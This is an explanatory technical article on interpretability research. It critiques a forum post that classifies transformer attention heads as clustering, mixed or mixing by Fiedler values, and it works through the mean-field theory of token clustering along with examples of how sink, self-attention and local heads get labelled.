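# Sorting attention heads into clustering, mixed and mixing roles, and testing whether the roles hold across prompts

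## Attention heads as graphs, and why tokens cluster

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between the words of a text in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. One head may keep information inside separate groups of words, while another spreads it over the whole text. *Part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this difference to label heads as clustering, mixed or mixing, and checks whether a head keeps its label when the text changes. The labels are based on graph theory. A mathematical theory of attention, in which words drift together like particles, gives a reason to expect groups.

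A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes a layer as two corrections that the network adds in turn to every vector. The feed-forward correction works on each token separately, so a token can get information from other tokens only through the attention correction, which depends on all of them.

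Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, Q, K and V, which come out of training. To update token i, whose vector is xᵢ, the head compares the query Qxᵢ with the key Kxⱼ of every token j and converts the comparisons into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₖ⟩)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for vectors of a given length is largest when they point the same way. The positive number β controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Token i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ AᵢⱼVxⱼ, where Q and K determine the weights Aᵢⱼ and V determines what each token contributes. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads.

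### The attention matrix as a graph

The weights Aᵢⱼ fill a square table, the attention matrix, with one row and one column per token. Row i shows how token i divides its attention, so each row sums to 1. Here is an invented matrix for the four-token prompt "red blue seven nine":

| | red | blue | seven | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **blue** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
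| **seven** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| **nine** | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The token "blue" gives 0.30 of its attention to "red", 0.60 to itself and 0.10 to the two numbers together. Columns need not sum to 1. The "blue" column sums to 1.12 and the "red" column to 0.88, so "blue" supplies slightly more than an equal share.

The matrix can be read as a graph in which the tokens are nodes and a line joins every two of them, weighted by how strongly they exchange information. Attention has a direction (0.40 from "red" to "blue", 0.30 the other way) and a plain graph has none, so the simplest weight for the line is the average, 0.35. The line between "seven" and "nine" weighs 0.40. The four lines between a colour and a number weigh 0.055, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.065, or 0.20 in all. This is a clustering head, because cutting those four lines separates the colours from the numbers and removes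 little weight. If all sixteen entries were 0.25 instead, the head would be a mixing head, because separating any two tokens from the other two would mean cutting lines with a total weight of 1.00. *Part 1* first rescales the matrix so that its columns, like its rows, sum to 1, and then uses a single number, the Fiedler value, to measure how easily the graph splits.

The model determines which entries a head can fill. BERT and ALBERT are bidirectional, so any token may attend to any other, before or after it. GPT-2 predicts the next token and uses a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. With the mask on, "red" in the example would give all of its attention to itself, and only "nine" could attend to all four tokens. The mask changes the graph regardless of the head's weights or the prompt, and it badly distorts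 the labels for GPT-2. The clustering theory covers the bidirectional case, though Rigollet notes that causal attention shows closely related phenomena.

### Tokens as attracting particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, asked what attention does to token vectors over a great many layers. (The paper has since gone into a journal: Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, cite it from the 2025 volume of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*.) Their model drops the feed-forward correction, keeps a single head, and treats the layer number as a continuous time t. Real transformers rescale the token vectors as they go, a step called layer normalisation. The model idealises this by giving every vector length 1, so that the tokens become points on a sphere in d dimensions. The most drastic simplification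 concerns the weights. Q, K and V all become the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. What remains is

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ), with Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩)

Here Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves. All the weights are positive, so every other token pulls on xᵢ, and the tokens most similar to xᵢ pull hardest.

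The inverse temperature β sets how selective the pull is. For example, a token might have an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.9 with a near neighbour and 0 with an unrelated token. At β = 0, each token gets a third of the attention. At β = 1, the shares are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. At β = 9, they are 0.71, 0.29 and about 0.0001, so the unrelated token contributes almost nothing to the average. Geshkovski and colleagues explain that β stands for a fixed scaling factor of 1/√d together with the typical size of Q and K. Training can therefore change β, and nobody sets it by hand in a trained model.

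The paper uses an interaction energy to study where the tokens end up. For n tokens, the energy is E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩), which is large when tokens point the same way and largest when they all sit at one point. E never falls as the tokens move. If V were minus the identity, E would fall instead and the tokens would spread out. In three or more dimensions, the tokens end up at a single point for any β and almost every starting arrangement. The paper takes this result from earlier work on synchronisation.

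When d is at least n and the tokens start at random positions, Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that the convergence is exponential. Their proof needs only the positivity of the attention weights, so it holds for arbitrary Q and K as long as V stays the identity. This calls for caution in interpreting heads, because in such a model the tokens would collapse to one point whether attention ran in tight groups or mixed freely. The attention graph would affect how fast the tokens converge and the path they take, but changing where they end up would require a different V.

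The speed of clustering depends strongly on β. For tokens that start at right angles to each other, the paper's equations give an initial growth rate of 2/(exp(β) + n − 1) for the inner product of any pair. With 32 tokens, the rate is 0.0625 at β = 0 and about 0.00025 at β = 9, which is about 250 times slower. Tokens that start close together still merge quickly. In the paper's simulations on a circle, tokens gathered into two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9 and stayed that way for a while. Such long-lived but temporary states are called metastable.

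The 2023 paper left the existence of these metastable states as an open problem. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved that they exist when tokens start in small, well-separated patches of the sphere. These tokens stay near their patches for a time of at least (ε/n)·exp((1 − α)β), which grows exponentially with β. Here ε measures the size of a patch, and α is the largest inner product between points in different patches after each patch is slightly enlarged. In one simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

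Suppose that in the metastable phase four tokens form two pairs, with the members of each pair at the same point and the two pairs at right angles. At β = 9, each token gives almost exactly half of its attention to each member of its own pair, itself included, and 0.00006 to each token in the other pair, so the graph is nearly split into two separate parts. At β = 1, with the tokens in the same positions, these weights are 0.37 and 0.13. Once all four tokens have merged, every entry in the attention matrix is 0.25 at any β. Within the theory, then, a head would show separated routing in the metastable phase and uniform mixing after the collapse.

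"Clustering" thus has two meanings. A token cluster is a group of tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction at a given layer. A clustering head is one whose attention graph nearly splits into disconnected parts. With identity matrices and a large β, token clusters and clustering heads occur together, because the attention weights depend only on the tokens' positions on the sphere. This would also make all heads in such a model alike. Trained heads have their own Q and K, and may well link tokens that are far apart on the sphere or ignore near neighbours.

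Later theory has qualified the prediction of collapse. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) prove that the random value matrices of an untrained network prevent collapse to a single cluster in the limit of infinitely many layers. With two tokens, there is a positive probability that they are drawn to opposite points of the sphere. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) train the feed-forward part of an idealised model and leave its attention fixed. The tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle ones, and can leave their clusters near the end. These theorems also concern simplified networks, so the behaviour of real ones has to be measured.

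### The study of trained models

*Part 1* is such a measurement. It opens a sequence of about ten posts, and its subtitle asks whether metastable token clusters exist in trained transformers. The author ran three families of models:

| Model | Layers | Vector dimension | Attention | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, medium, large, XL | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 768, 1024, 1280, 1600 | causal | separate for each layer |
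| BERT base, large | 12, 24 | 768, 1024 | bidirectional | separate for each layer |
| ALBERT base, xlarge | 12, 24, 36 or 48 passes | 768, 2048 | bidirectional | one set for all layers |

GPT-2 large and ALBERT base also ran as untrained controls, the same architectures with random weights.

Unlike the other models, ALBERT applies a single transformer block repeatedly, so every layer uses the same weights. This matches the theory, where the matrices stay constant over time, and Geshkovski and colleagues had used ALBERT XLarge (on a single Wikipedia paragraph) to illustrate clustering. Because the block repeats, the author could also apply it beyond the model's normal depth, up to 48 times instead of 12 for ALBERT base. The shared weights also help in studying individual heads. In GPT-2 or BERT, heads with the same number in different layers have different weights, but head 3 at the second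 layer of ALBERT is the same unit as head 3 at the twentieth. If its attention changes in between, the change must come from the token vectors.

The experiments ran the models on eight natural prompts. The shortest, at about 23 tokens, consists of two unrelated sentences. The others run from about 306 to 512 tokens: an academic text on positional encoding, Python code, a Wikipedia passage on Charlotte Brontë, Sullivan Ballou's 1861 letter to his wife, mathematical LaTeX, an English excerpt from the *Iliad*, and a French excerpt from Camus's *L'Étranger*. A ninth input, a long row of full stops, served as a control. The prompts are varied for such a small set, but with only one passage of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether an effect comes from French, for example, or from this particular passage of Camus.

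The post mainly measures token clustering by the share of token pairs whose inner product exceeds 0.9. On real prompts, this share was 0.87 to 0.97 in trained GPT-2 small but only about 0.01 to 0.16 in GPT-2 large and XL. In ALBERT base, it was near 0 after the normal 12 passes and near 1 after far more. In ALBERT xlarge, it stayed below about 0.30 even after 48 passes. The post still calls clustering universal, partly based on a clustering algorithm with a weak criterion, since it counts as few as two tokens as a cluster.

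In the untrained controls, ALBERT reached 1.0 by about the third layer on every prompt, and GPT-2 large levelled off around 0.75, well above its trained version. These results need not conflict with the theorem of Fedorov and colleagues, because its noise seems to require fresh random matrices at each layer, which GPT-2 has but ALBERT does not.

In every trained model and on every prompt, the interaction energy also fell at one layer or more, which the identity-weight theory rules out. The author suspects the value matrix, since a trained V can push tokens apart in some directions. This is plausible, but the author compares token vectors from one whole layer to the next, and Isobe and colleagues show that a trained feed-forward part can undo clustering by itself. We therefore can't tell from the energy figures alone which of the two causes the energy to fall.

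*Part 1* is a forum post and has not been peer reviewed. It prints excerpts of its code and refers to a public repository, so readers can check the work. Some of its claims about the theory also need checking. It treats metastable states as proven for identity matrices in general, but the existing proof covers only well-separated starting positions. It also reports falsifying a prediction that tokens converge faster in higher dimensions, and attributes that prediction to Theorem 6.1 in the 2023 paper. The theorem states that the tokens converge but gives no rate.

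The labels for heads come from the same runs, and they raise the questions of what kind of routing each head does and whether that depends on the prompt. *Part 1* calls a head stable if it gets the same label on every prompt and variable if its label changes. It takes a stable head's role to be a property of the weights and a variable head's role to be content-driven. The attention formula includes both the weights and the prompt, since Q and K come from training and the vectors xᵢ carry the prompt. A label computed from the finished matrix A does not by itself show which of them produced it.

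## How a head gets its label

*Part 1* bases its labels on the Fiedler value, which its code computes for each head at each layer and then averages over layers.

### Why entropy is not enough

A simpler summary of an attention matrix is its entropy, which measures how widely each token spreads its attention. For token i, it is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ

and the average over all n tokens is the entropy of the head. It is 0 if every token attends to just one token, and ln n if every token attends equally to all of them. The matrix for "red blue seven nine" has an entropy of 1.00, and the maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39.

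*Part 1* also measures entropy and treats it as a stand-in for the inverse temperature β. For example, for the token with inner products of 1, 0.9 and 0, entropy falls from 1.02 at β = 1 to 0.60 at β = 9. The post reports that entropy falls with depth on real prompts and infers that the models operate at high β, where the theory predicts long-lived clusters. But entropy also depends on where the tokens are, which weakens this inference. Once all the tokens have merged, entropy is at its maximum whatever the value of β.

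The bigger problem with labelling heads by entropy is that entropy ignores where the attention goes. Two invented heads on the same four tokens show this. In the hub head, every token gives 0.85 of its attention to "red" and 0.05 to each of the other three. In the pair head, each token gives 0.85 to its partner ("red" to "blue", "seven" to "nine", and the reverse) and 0.05 to each of the other three, including itself. Every row of both attention matrices contains the same four numbers, so both heads have the same entropy, 0.59. But the hub head sends information from "red" to the whole prompt, while the pair head keeps most information within the two pairs. Telling them apart requires a measure of how the tokens are connected.

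### Balancing the matrix

Before measuring connectivity, the code applies Sinkhorn normalisation. It divides every entry by the sum of its row, then every entry by the sum of its column:

Aᵢⱼ ← Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ Aᵢₖ, then Aᵢⱼ ← Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ Aₖⱼ

The second division changes the row sums set by the first, so the code repeats both steps until the matrix stops changing. If all entries are positive, the process converges to a doubly stochastic matrix P, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The code keeps all entries positive by raising any entry below 10⁻¹² to that value.

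In the matrix for "red blue seven nine", the rows already sum to 1 and the columns sum to 0.88, 1.12, 1.10 and 0.90. After the first division by columns, the rows sum to 1.024, 0.980, 0.990 and 1.006. Further rounds remove these differences. The table shows each entry before and after the whole procedure:

| | red | blue | seven | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0.50 → 0.557 | 0.40 → 0.347 | 0.06 → 0.053 | 0.04 → 0.043 |
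| **blue** | 0.30 → 0.350 | 0.60 → 0.545 | 0.04 → 0.037 | 0.06 → 0.068 |
| **seven** | 0.05 → 0.058 | 0.05 → 0.045 | 0.55 → 0.504 | 0.35 → 0.392 |
| **nine** | 0.03 → 0.034 | 0.07 → 0.062 | 0.45 → 0.406 | 0.45 → 0.497 |

The changes are small because no token received much more attention than the others. About 10% of each token's attention still goes to the other pair.

*Part 1* justifies this step with the clustering theory. According to the post, a doubly stochastic matrix is the balanced form that a gradient flow would produce, where a gradient flow always moves the tokens in the direction that raises the interaction energy fastest. But a trained model averages the value vectors with the original weights A, not P, so the graph describes a rebalanced version of the head.

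Rebalancing removes differences in popularity, which leaves no structure in the hub head. All four rows of that matrix are identical, so dividing each column by its sum once turns every entry into 0.25, the same as uniform attention. The method then can't distinguish a head in which every token attends to "red" from one in which every token attends equally to all tokens. *Part 1* records how far the original matrix was from doubly stochastic, which would distinguish the two, but the label does not use that record. Rebalancing therefore matters most for heads with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention without supplying useful content.

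### The Fiedler value

Balancing leaves small differences in direction ("red" gives 0.347 to "blue" and gets 0.350 back), so the code averages the two:

W = (P + Pᵀ)/2

Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, the line between "red" and "blue" weighs 0.349, and the line between "seven" and "nine" weighs 0.399. The four lines between a colour and a number weigh 0.055, 0.039, 0.041 and 0.065, which add up to 0.200.

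The next step is to form the normalised Laplacian of the graph,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of W. After Sinkhorn normalisation, these row sums are all 1, so L is simply I − W. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector x satisfies Lx = λx. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because multiplying L by a vector with the same value for every token gives 0. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the Fiedler value.

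An equivalent definition shows why this number measures how easily the graph splits. Give each token i a number xᵢ, such that the numbers sum to 0 and are not all 0. Then

λ₂ = the smallest possible value of Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σᵢ xᵢ²

Two linked tokens add to the numerator if their numbers differ, and they add more if the link is strong. Since the numbers must sum to 0, they can't all be the same. The numerator is smallest when the numbers are equal within groups and change where the links are weak.

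For the example, let x be 1 for the two colours and −1 for the two numbers. The lines within each pair then add nothing to the numerator. The four lines between the pairs each have a squared difference of 4, and their weights total 0.200, so the numerator is 4 × 0.200 = 0.80. The denominator is 4, which gives a ratio of 0.20. Other choices of x lower the ratio only in the fourth decimal place, so the Fiedler value is 0.20. The four eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 0.79 and 0.90.

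If the two pairs exchanged no attention, the numerator would be 0 and so would the Fiedler value. With uniform attention, every permitted choice of x gives a ratio of 1, so the Fiedler value is 1. The pair head, which sends 10% of its attention between the pairs, has a Fiedler value of 0.20 and the hub head has a value of 1, so this measure clearly separates two heads that entropy could not distinguish.

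The label uses only λ₂, but *Part 1* also uses the other eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups at each layer. A graph with several nearly separate groups has as many eigenvalues near 0 as it has groups. The code lists the eigenvalues of the balanced attention matrix from largest to smallest and looks for the widest gap. In the example they are 1, 0.80, 0.21 and 0.10, so the widest gap comes after the second one, which correctly indicates two groups.

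### What the code does with self-attention

The calculation so far follows the textbook formula, in which a token's attention to itself counts towards its row sum. The published code seems to do something different. It calls `laplacian` with `normed=True`, which matches a function in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing. According to its documentation, the SciPy function sets the diagonal of the matrix to zero before normalising. *Part 1* does not show where the code imports the function from, but if it is SciPy's, the graph excludes self-attention.

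The effect is easy to work out when every token gives the same share s to itself. Without the diagonal, all row sums are 1 − s, and dividing by them gives

λ₂ (diagonal ignored) = λ₂ (textbook) / (1 − s)

In the four-token example, the self-attention shares in P vary but average 0.53. This raises the Fiedler value from 0.20 to 0.42, which moves the head from clustering to mixed.

In a long prompt, the correction is tiny if tokens spread their attention evenly within their groups. With 450 tokens in two equal groups, each token gives less than half a percent of its attention to itself. But if a head concentrates on self-attention, the correction stays large however long the prompt is. Suppose each token gives 80% of its attention to itself and spreads the other 20% evenly over the whole prompt. The textbook value is 0.20, which would make this a clustering head with each token as its own group.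 Ignoring the diagonal leaves only the evenly spread part, which gives a value of about 1, so the head is a mixing head.

The second reading has some merit, since attention from a token to itself moves nothing between tokens. But the label then describes only the information that a head passes between tokens, so a mixing head may still leave most information where it was.

### Whether the Sinkhorn step is neutral

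Rebalancing alone could in principle shift the Fiedler value. Liu (2026) argues in *The Homogeneity Trap* that maximum-entropy constraints on doubly stochastic matrices systematically suppress the second singular value. In the worked example, the second singular value of P is 0.80, and the Fiedler value is 1 minus this singular value, so suppressing it would raise the Fiedler value and make heads look more like mixing heads.

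Liu's argument concerns networks built with such matrices, though, and *Part 1* only rescales a matrix the head has already produced. Sinkhorn normalisation finds the doubly stochastic matrix closest to the original in relative entropy, so it flattens the matrix no more than balancing requires. Rebalancing makes no difference in the example, because averaging the original A with its transpose also gives a Fiedler value of 0.20. The hub head has a value of 1 either way. These are simple cases, and heads that combine a popular token with separate groups could react quite differently.

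Rebalancing takes more rounds the closer a head is to splitting. In the example, each round multiplies the imbalance between the two pairs by about 0.64, which is the square of 1 − 0.20. At a Fiedler value of 0.01, the factor is 0.98, and ten rounds would leave about 82% of the original imbalance. *Part 1* names a maximum number of rounds and a tolerance but does not give their values. The Python library pygmtools has its own Sinkhorn function, which stops after 10 iterations by default.

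For bidirectional models, stopping early should rarely change a label, since a head that converges this slowly is usually far below the first cutoff. Stopping early is a more serious problem for GPT-2 because of its causal mask.

### From values to labels

To label a head on a given prompt, *Part 1* takes the average F of its Fiedler values over the active layers, those where the token vectors still occupy at least about ten directions. It then applies two cuts:

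| Average Fiedler value F | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | clustering |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | mixed |
| above 0.7 | mixing |

For GPT-2, the code instead applies the same cuts to the difference between the Fiedler value and a baseline for the causal mask.

The post does not derive 0.3 and 0.7. They are round numbers equally far from 0.5, and nothing in the clustering theory singles them out. We can still work out what they mean by calculating how much attention has to leak between groups for a head to reach each value.

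### How much leakage the cuts allow

Suppose a prompt has two groups of m tokens each, and every token spreads a share d of its attention evenly over the other group and 1 − d evenly over its own. (Here d is no longer the dimension of the vectors.) The link between two tokens is then (1 − d)/m if they are in the same group and d/m if they are not. The matrix of these links is already symmetric and doubly stochastic, so Sinkhorn normalisation leaves it unchanged.

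Let x be 1 for every token in the first group and −1 for every token in the second. Multiplying W by x gives each token in the first group

(1 − d)·1 + d·(−1) = 1 − 2d

and each token in the second group −(1 − 2d). So Wx = (1 − 2d)x, and since L = I − W, we get Lx = 2d·x. The remaining eigenvectors have numbers that sum to 0 within each group. W averages them to 0, so they all have the eigenvalue 1. The complete list is therefore 0, 2d and a row of 1s, and

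λ₂ = 2d

as long as d is at most one half, which is the leakage under uniform attention. The cut at 0.3 corresponds to a leakage of 15%, and the cut at 0.7 to 35%. The four-token example, with its leakage of about 10%, fits the formula although its attention is slightly uneven.

With k equal groups, let each token again give 1 − d to its own group and divide the share d evenly among the other k − 1. Now choose one number per group, so that the k numbers sum to 0. If a token's own group has the number a, the numbers of the other groups sum to −a, and multiplying by W gives the token

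(1 − d)·a + (d/(k − 1))·(−a) = a·(1 − dk/(k − 1))

Subtracting from 1 gives the Fiedler value:

λ₂ = dk/(k − 1)

For k = 2, this is 2d again. Solving for d gives the leakage at each cut:

| Equal groups | Clustering below | Mixing above | Leakage under uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 24% | 56% | 80% |
| 10 | 27% | 63% | 90% |
| 50 | 29% | 69% | 98% |

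The last column explains the pattern. With more groups, more of the prompt lies outside a token's own group, so even a head that ignores the groups sends a larger share of its attention to other groups. This share, the leakage, is (k − 1)/k for uniform attention, and the Fiedler value is the head's actual leakage divided by that amount. A clustering head therefore leaks less than 30% of what uniform attention would, and a mixing head leaks more than 70%. On this reading the cuts are reasonable but arbitrary, since cuts at 0.25 and 0.75 would have been just as easy to defend and would have given some heads different labels.

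If the code ignores the diagonal, the percentages are shares of the attention that a token gives to other tokens. For the prompt of about 23 tokens, with two equal groups and evenly spread attention, this moves the cuts from 15% and 35% of all attention to about 14% and 33%. For the longer prompts the shift is negligible, unless the head's attention goes mostly from each token to itself.

### Groups of unequal size

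Real groups are rarely equal, and the definition of λ₂ as a minimum shows what happens then. Pick any group that makes up a fraction p of the tokens and sends an average share d of its attention outside. Give its members the number 1 − p and everyone else −p, so that the numbers sum to 0. Every link across the boundary then has a difference of 1, which makes the numerator npd, while the denominator is np(1 − p). Since λ₂ is the smallest ratio that any choice of numbers can achieve,

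λ₂ ≤ d/(1 − p)

The mixing label is quite informative because it limits how much attention any group of tokens in the prompt can keep within itself. At a layer where the Fiedler value is above 0.7, any half of the tokens must send more than 35% of its attention to the other half. For small groups, the minimum share sent outside the group is close to 70%.

The clustering label guarantees much less, because a single well-separated group can produce it. Suppose that in a prompt of 450 tokens, two tokens give 90% of their attention to each other, and the other 448 attend evenly among themselves. With d = 0.10 and p = 2/450, the Fiedler value can be at most about 0.10. If this pattern continues through the active layers, the head counts as a clustering head even though almost all of the prompt mixes freely. The Fiedler value can also be low without distinct groups, for example if each token attends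 only to its near neighbours, so that information moves along the prompt in short steps.

*Part 1* computes the rank correlation, across layers, between the average Fiedler value of all heads in a layer and the number of token clusters that the paper's clustering algorithm finds there. It treats a correlation below −0.4 as a sign that attention follows the clusters, and reports a negative correlation for the bidirectional models. This gives some support to the idea that low Fiedler values are related to token clusters. But both quantities may change with depth for separate reasons, which would correlate them anyway. And since the comparison averages over all heads, it can't show whether an individual head with a value of 0.25 belongs in a different class from one with 0.35.

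## What the labels say about familiar attention patterns

The leakage figures assume that a head divides the prompt into groups. Many heads in trained models do something simpler, such as attending to the previous token or putting most of their attention on a punctuation mark. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) catalogued such patterns in the 144 heads of BERT base, using 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. These patterns are good test cases for the labels because it is fairly clear what the heads do, and the Fiedler values of simple versions can be calculated exactly.

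### Attention sinks

BERT's input format places a separator token after each piece of text. Most segments contained two separators among 128 tokens, so an even spread of attention would have given them about 1/64 of the total. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to a separator is a "no-op", which a head uses when its usual function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to the separator. They also measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the response for attention to separators is very small. They doubt that the separators collect information about the whole segment for other heads to use, because the separators would then have to attend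 broadly, and they give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

In a pure sink head, all rows of the attention matrix are identical. As with the hub head, balancing makes the matrix uniform, so the Fiedler value is 1 and the head counts as a mixing head. The separators in BERT attend to each other more than ordinary tokens attend to them, but this barely changes the result. Suppose 126 ordinary tokens each give 60% of their attention to two separators, the separators give 90% to themselves and each other, and all remaining attention is spread evenly over the ordinary tokens. The Fiedler value is 0.93, or 0.97 if the code ignores self-attention.

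A pure sink head adds the sink's value vector to every token. If that vector is large, the head broadcasts the sink to the whole prompt, and if it is close to zero, the head does almost nothing. The attention graph is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the value matrix.

An experiment on another model suggests that uniform attention is a poor substitute for a sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that about 60% of attention lands on sinks, defined broadly to include line breaks and the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token window. Oskin then spread a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens, which did more damage than switching the head off at both layers tested. The Sinkhorn step makes a similar substitution when it turns a sink head into a uniform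 one. Mistral-7B is a causal model, so the result applies to BERT only by analogy, but it is evidence against describing a sink head as one that mixes freely.

Few heads send everything to the sink, and balancing has an even stranger effect on those that send only most of it. Suppose that every token gives 99% of its attention to a sink and spreads the last 1% over its own half of the prompt. (The sink spreads its own 1% over both halves.) Balancing shrinks the sink's column until it sums to 1, so each of the n tokens now gives the sink only 1/n of its attention. Since each row must still sum to 1, the last 1% expands to fill nearly all of it. The two halves are connected only through the sink, and

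λ₂ = 1/n

which is about 0.002 for 450 tokens. This is a clustering head. If the last 1% covered the whole prompt instead, the value would be 1 and the head would be a mixing head. The label therefore depends entirely on the small share of attention that does not go to the sink.

Even a single token can change the label. Suppose that in a prompt of 450 tokens, one direct object gives 90% of its attention to its verb, every other token gives 90% to the separator, and all of them spread the remaining 10% evenly. The direct object lowers the head's value from 1, which would make it a pure sink head, to 0.64, which makes it mixed. One could defend this result, since the link from object to verb may be the only useful thing the head does on this prompt. But a reader would hardly guess from the label "mixed" that 449 of the 450 tokens attend mostly to a separator.

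### Attention to neighbouring tokens

Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that give more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five that give more than half to the next one. An idealised previous-token head gives all of its attention to the previous token. If the first token attends to the last, the tokens form a ring and the attention matrix is already doubly stochastic, so Sinkhorn normalisation doesn't change it. After the code averages the matrix with its transpose, each token is linked to each of its two neighbours with weight one half. An idealised next-token head produces the same graph.

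For the rings in this section, the smallest ratio in the definition of λ₂ comes from a slow wave around the ring, xⱼ = cos(2πj/n). A link between tokens r places apart then contributes 1 − cos(2πr/n), so that

λ₂ = the average of 1 − cos(2πr/n) over the distances r at which the head attends

with each distance weighted by the attention it gets. For the previous-token head, r is always 1 and

λ₂ = 1 − cos(2π/n)

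This value is 0.037 for a prompt of 23 tokens and about 0.0001 for one of 450. It is below 0.3 for any prompt of at least eight tokens, so this head would be labelled clustering on every prompt in the study.

The ring has no groups, though. It splits easily because cutting two links separates it into halves, and the cuts can go anywhere. In a similar example in SciPy's documentation, the method divides a slightly noisy chain of 35 nodes into its first 18 and last 17. The eighteenth node differs from its neighbours only in being in the middle.

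*Part 1*'s estimate of the number of groups also works poorly on this pattern. The eigenvalues of a long ring have no wide gap, so the code falls back on counting the eigenvalues of the balanced matrix that exceed 0.5. For the symmetrised ring of 450 tokens, that gives about 150 groups.

The low Fiedler value does correctly indicate slow mixing. A previous-token head moves information only one place per layer, so distant parts of the prompt stay separate for many layers. "Local" would describe the head better than "clustering", which suggests that some tokens belong together and others do not.

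Real heads also attend to other tokens, and the label depends on how they distribute that attention. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the previous token. If it spreads the other 40% evenly over a long prompt, the Fiedler value is about 0.40 and the head is mixed. If the 40% goes to a sink, balancing removes nearly all of it, the value drops to about 0.002, and the head is a clustering head. The second case could be common, given how much attention separators receive in BERT.

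Mixtures like these are typical in Mistral-7B. Oskin sorted the model's attention, excluding what goes to sinks, into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or copying from an earlier occurrence of a word. In the median head, the largest operation accounts for only 23% of this attention. About half of the non-sink attention across all heads goes to the token itself or the 64 tokens before it. A bidirectional head that divided its attention the same way and spread the other half evenly over a long prompt would have a value of about 0.5.

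Now consider a head that attends evenly to the ten tokens on each side, again on a ring. With 23 tokens, this window covers 20 of the 22 other tokens and the Fiedler value is about 0.95. With 450 tokens, it is about 0.004. As long as the window is short compared with the prompt, the formula simplifies to

λ₂ ≈ 2π² × (average of r²) / n²

The average of r² for this window is 38.5, which gives λ₂ ≈ 760/n², so doubling the prompt length divides λ₂ by about four. Under the exact formula, the head is mixing for prompts of up to 28 tokens, mixed from 29 to 48, and clustering from 49 onwards.

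More generally, a head with an even window is a clustering head if the window covers less than about 45% of the prompt, and a mixing head if it covers more than about 75%. Each label fairly describes the head's behavior on the prompt used to compute it, since a window of ten tokens on each side covers almost all of a 23-token prompt. But the head follows the same rule on every prompt. In the study, it would be a mixing head on the two unrelated sentences and a clustering head on the seven longer texts, so prompt length alone would make it a variable head.

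### Attention to the token itself

A head that gives 99% of its attention to the token itself and spreads the other 1% evenly is a more extreme version of the earlier head with 80% self-attention. Its Fiedler value is 0.01 if the code counts self-attention, which makes it a clustering head, but n/(n − 1) if the code ignores self-attention (1.002 for 450 tokens), which makes it a mixing head.

The `laplacian` function in the code of *Part 1* very probably comes from SciPy, whose version ignores the diagonal. The post imports other functions from SciPy, and its call to `eigh` uses an argument, `subset_by_index`, that SciPy's version accepts but NumPy's does not. This head would therefore most likely get the mixing label.

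Clark and colleagues found that most BERT heads give little attention to the current token, so how the labels treat that attention matters less for BERT than how they treat sinks. In Mistral-7B, the current token gets 7.2% of the attention that does not go to sinks.

The table collects the test cases, together with plain uniform attention for comparison. The prompt has 450 tokens unless the table gives another length.

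| Pattern | Fiedler value | Label | What the head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 1 | mixing | gives every token the average of the whole prompt |
| Everything to one sink | 1 | mixing | adds the same vector to every token, often a negligible one |
| 99% to a sink, 1% within two halves | 0.002 | clustering | almost the same as the pure sink head |
| Previous token, on a ring | 0.0001 | clustering | moves information one place along the prompt |
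| Ten tokens on each side, 23 tokens | 0.95 | mixing | averages nearly the whole prompt |
| Ten tokens on each side, 450 tokens | 0.004 | clustering | averages a small neighbourhood |
| 99% to itself, diagonal included | 0.01 | clustering | leaves almost all information where it is |
| 99% to itself, diagonal ignored | 1.002 | mixing | leaves almost all information where it is |

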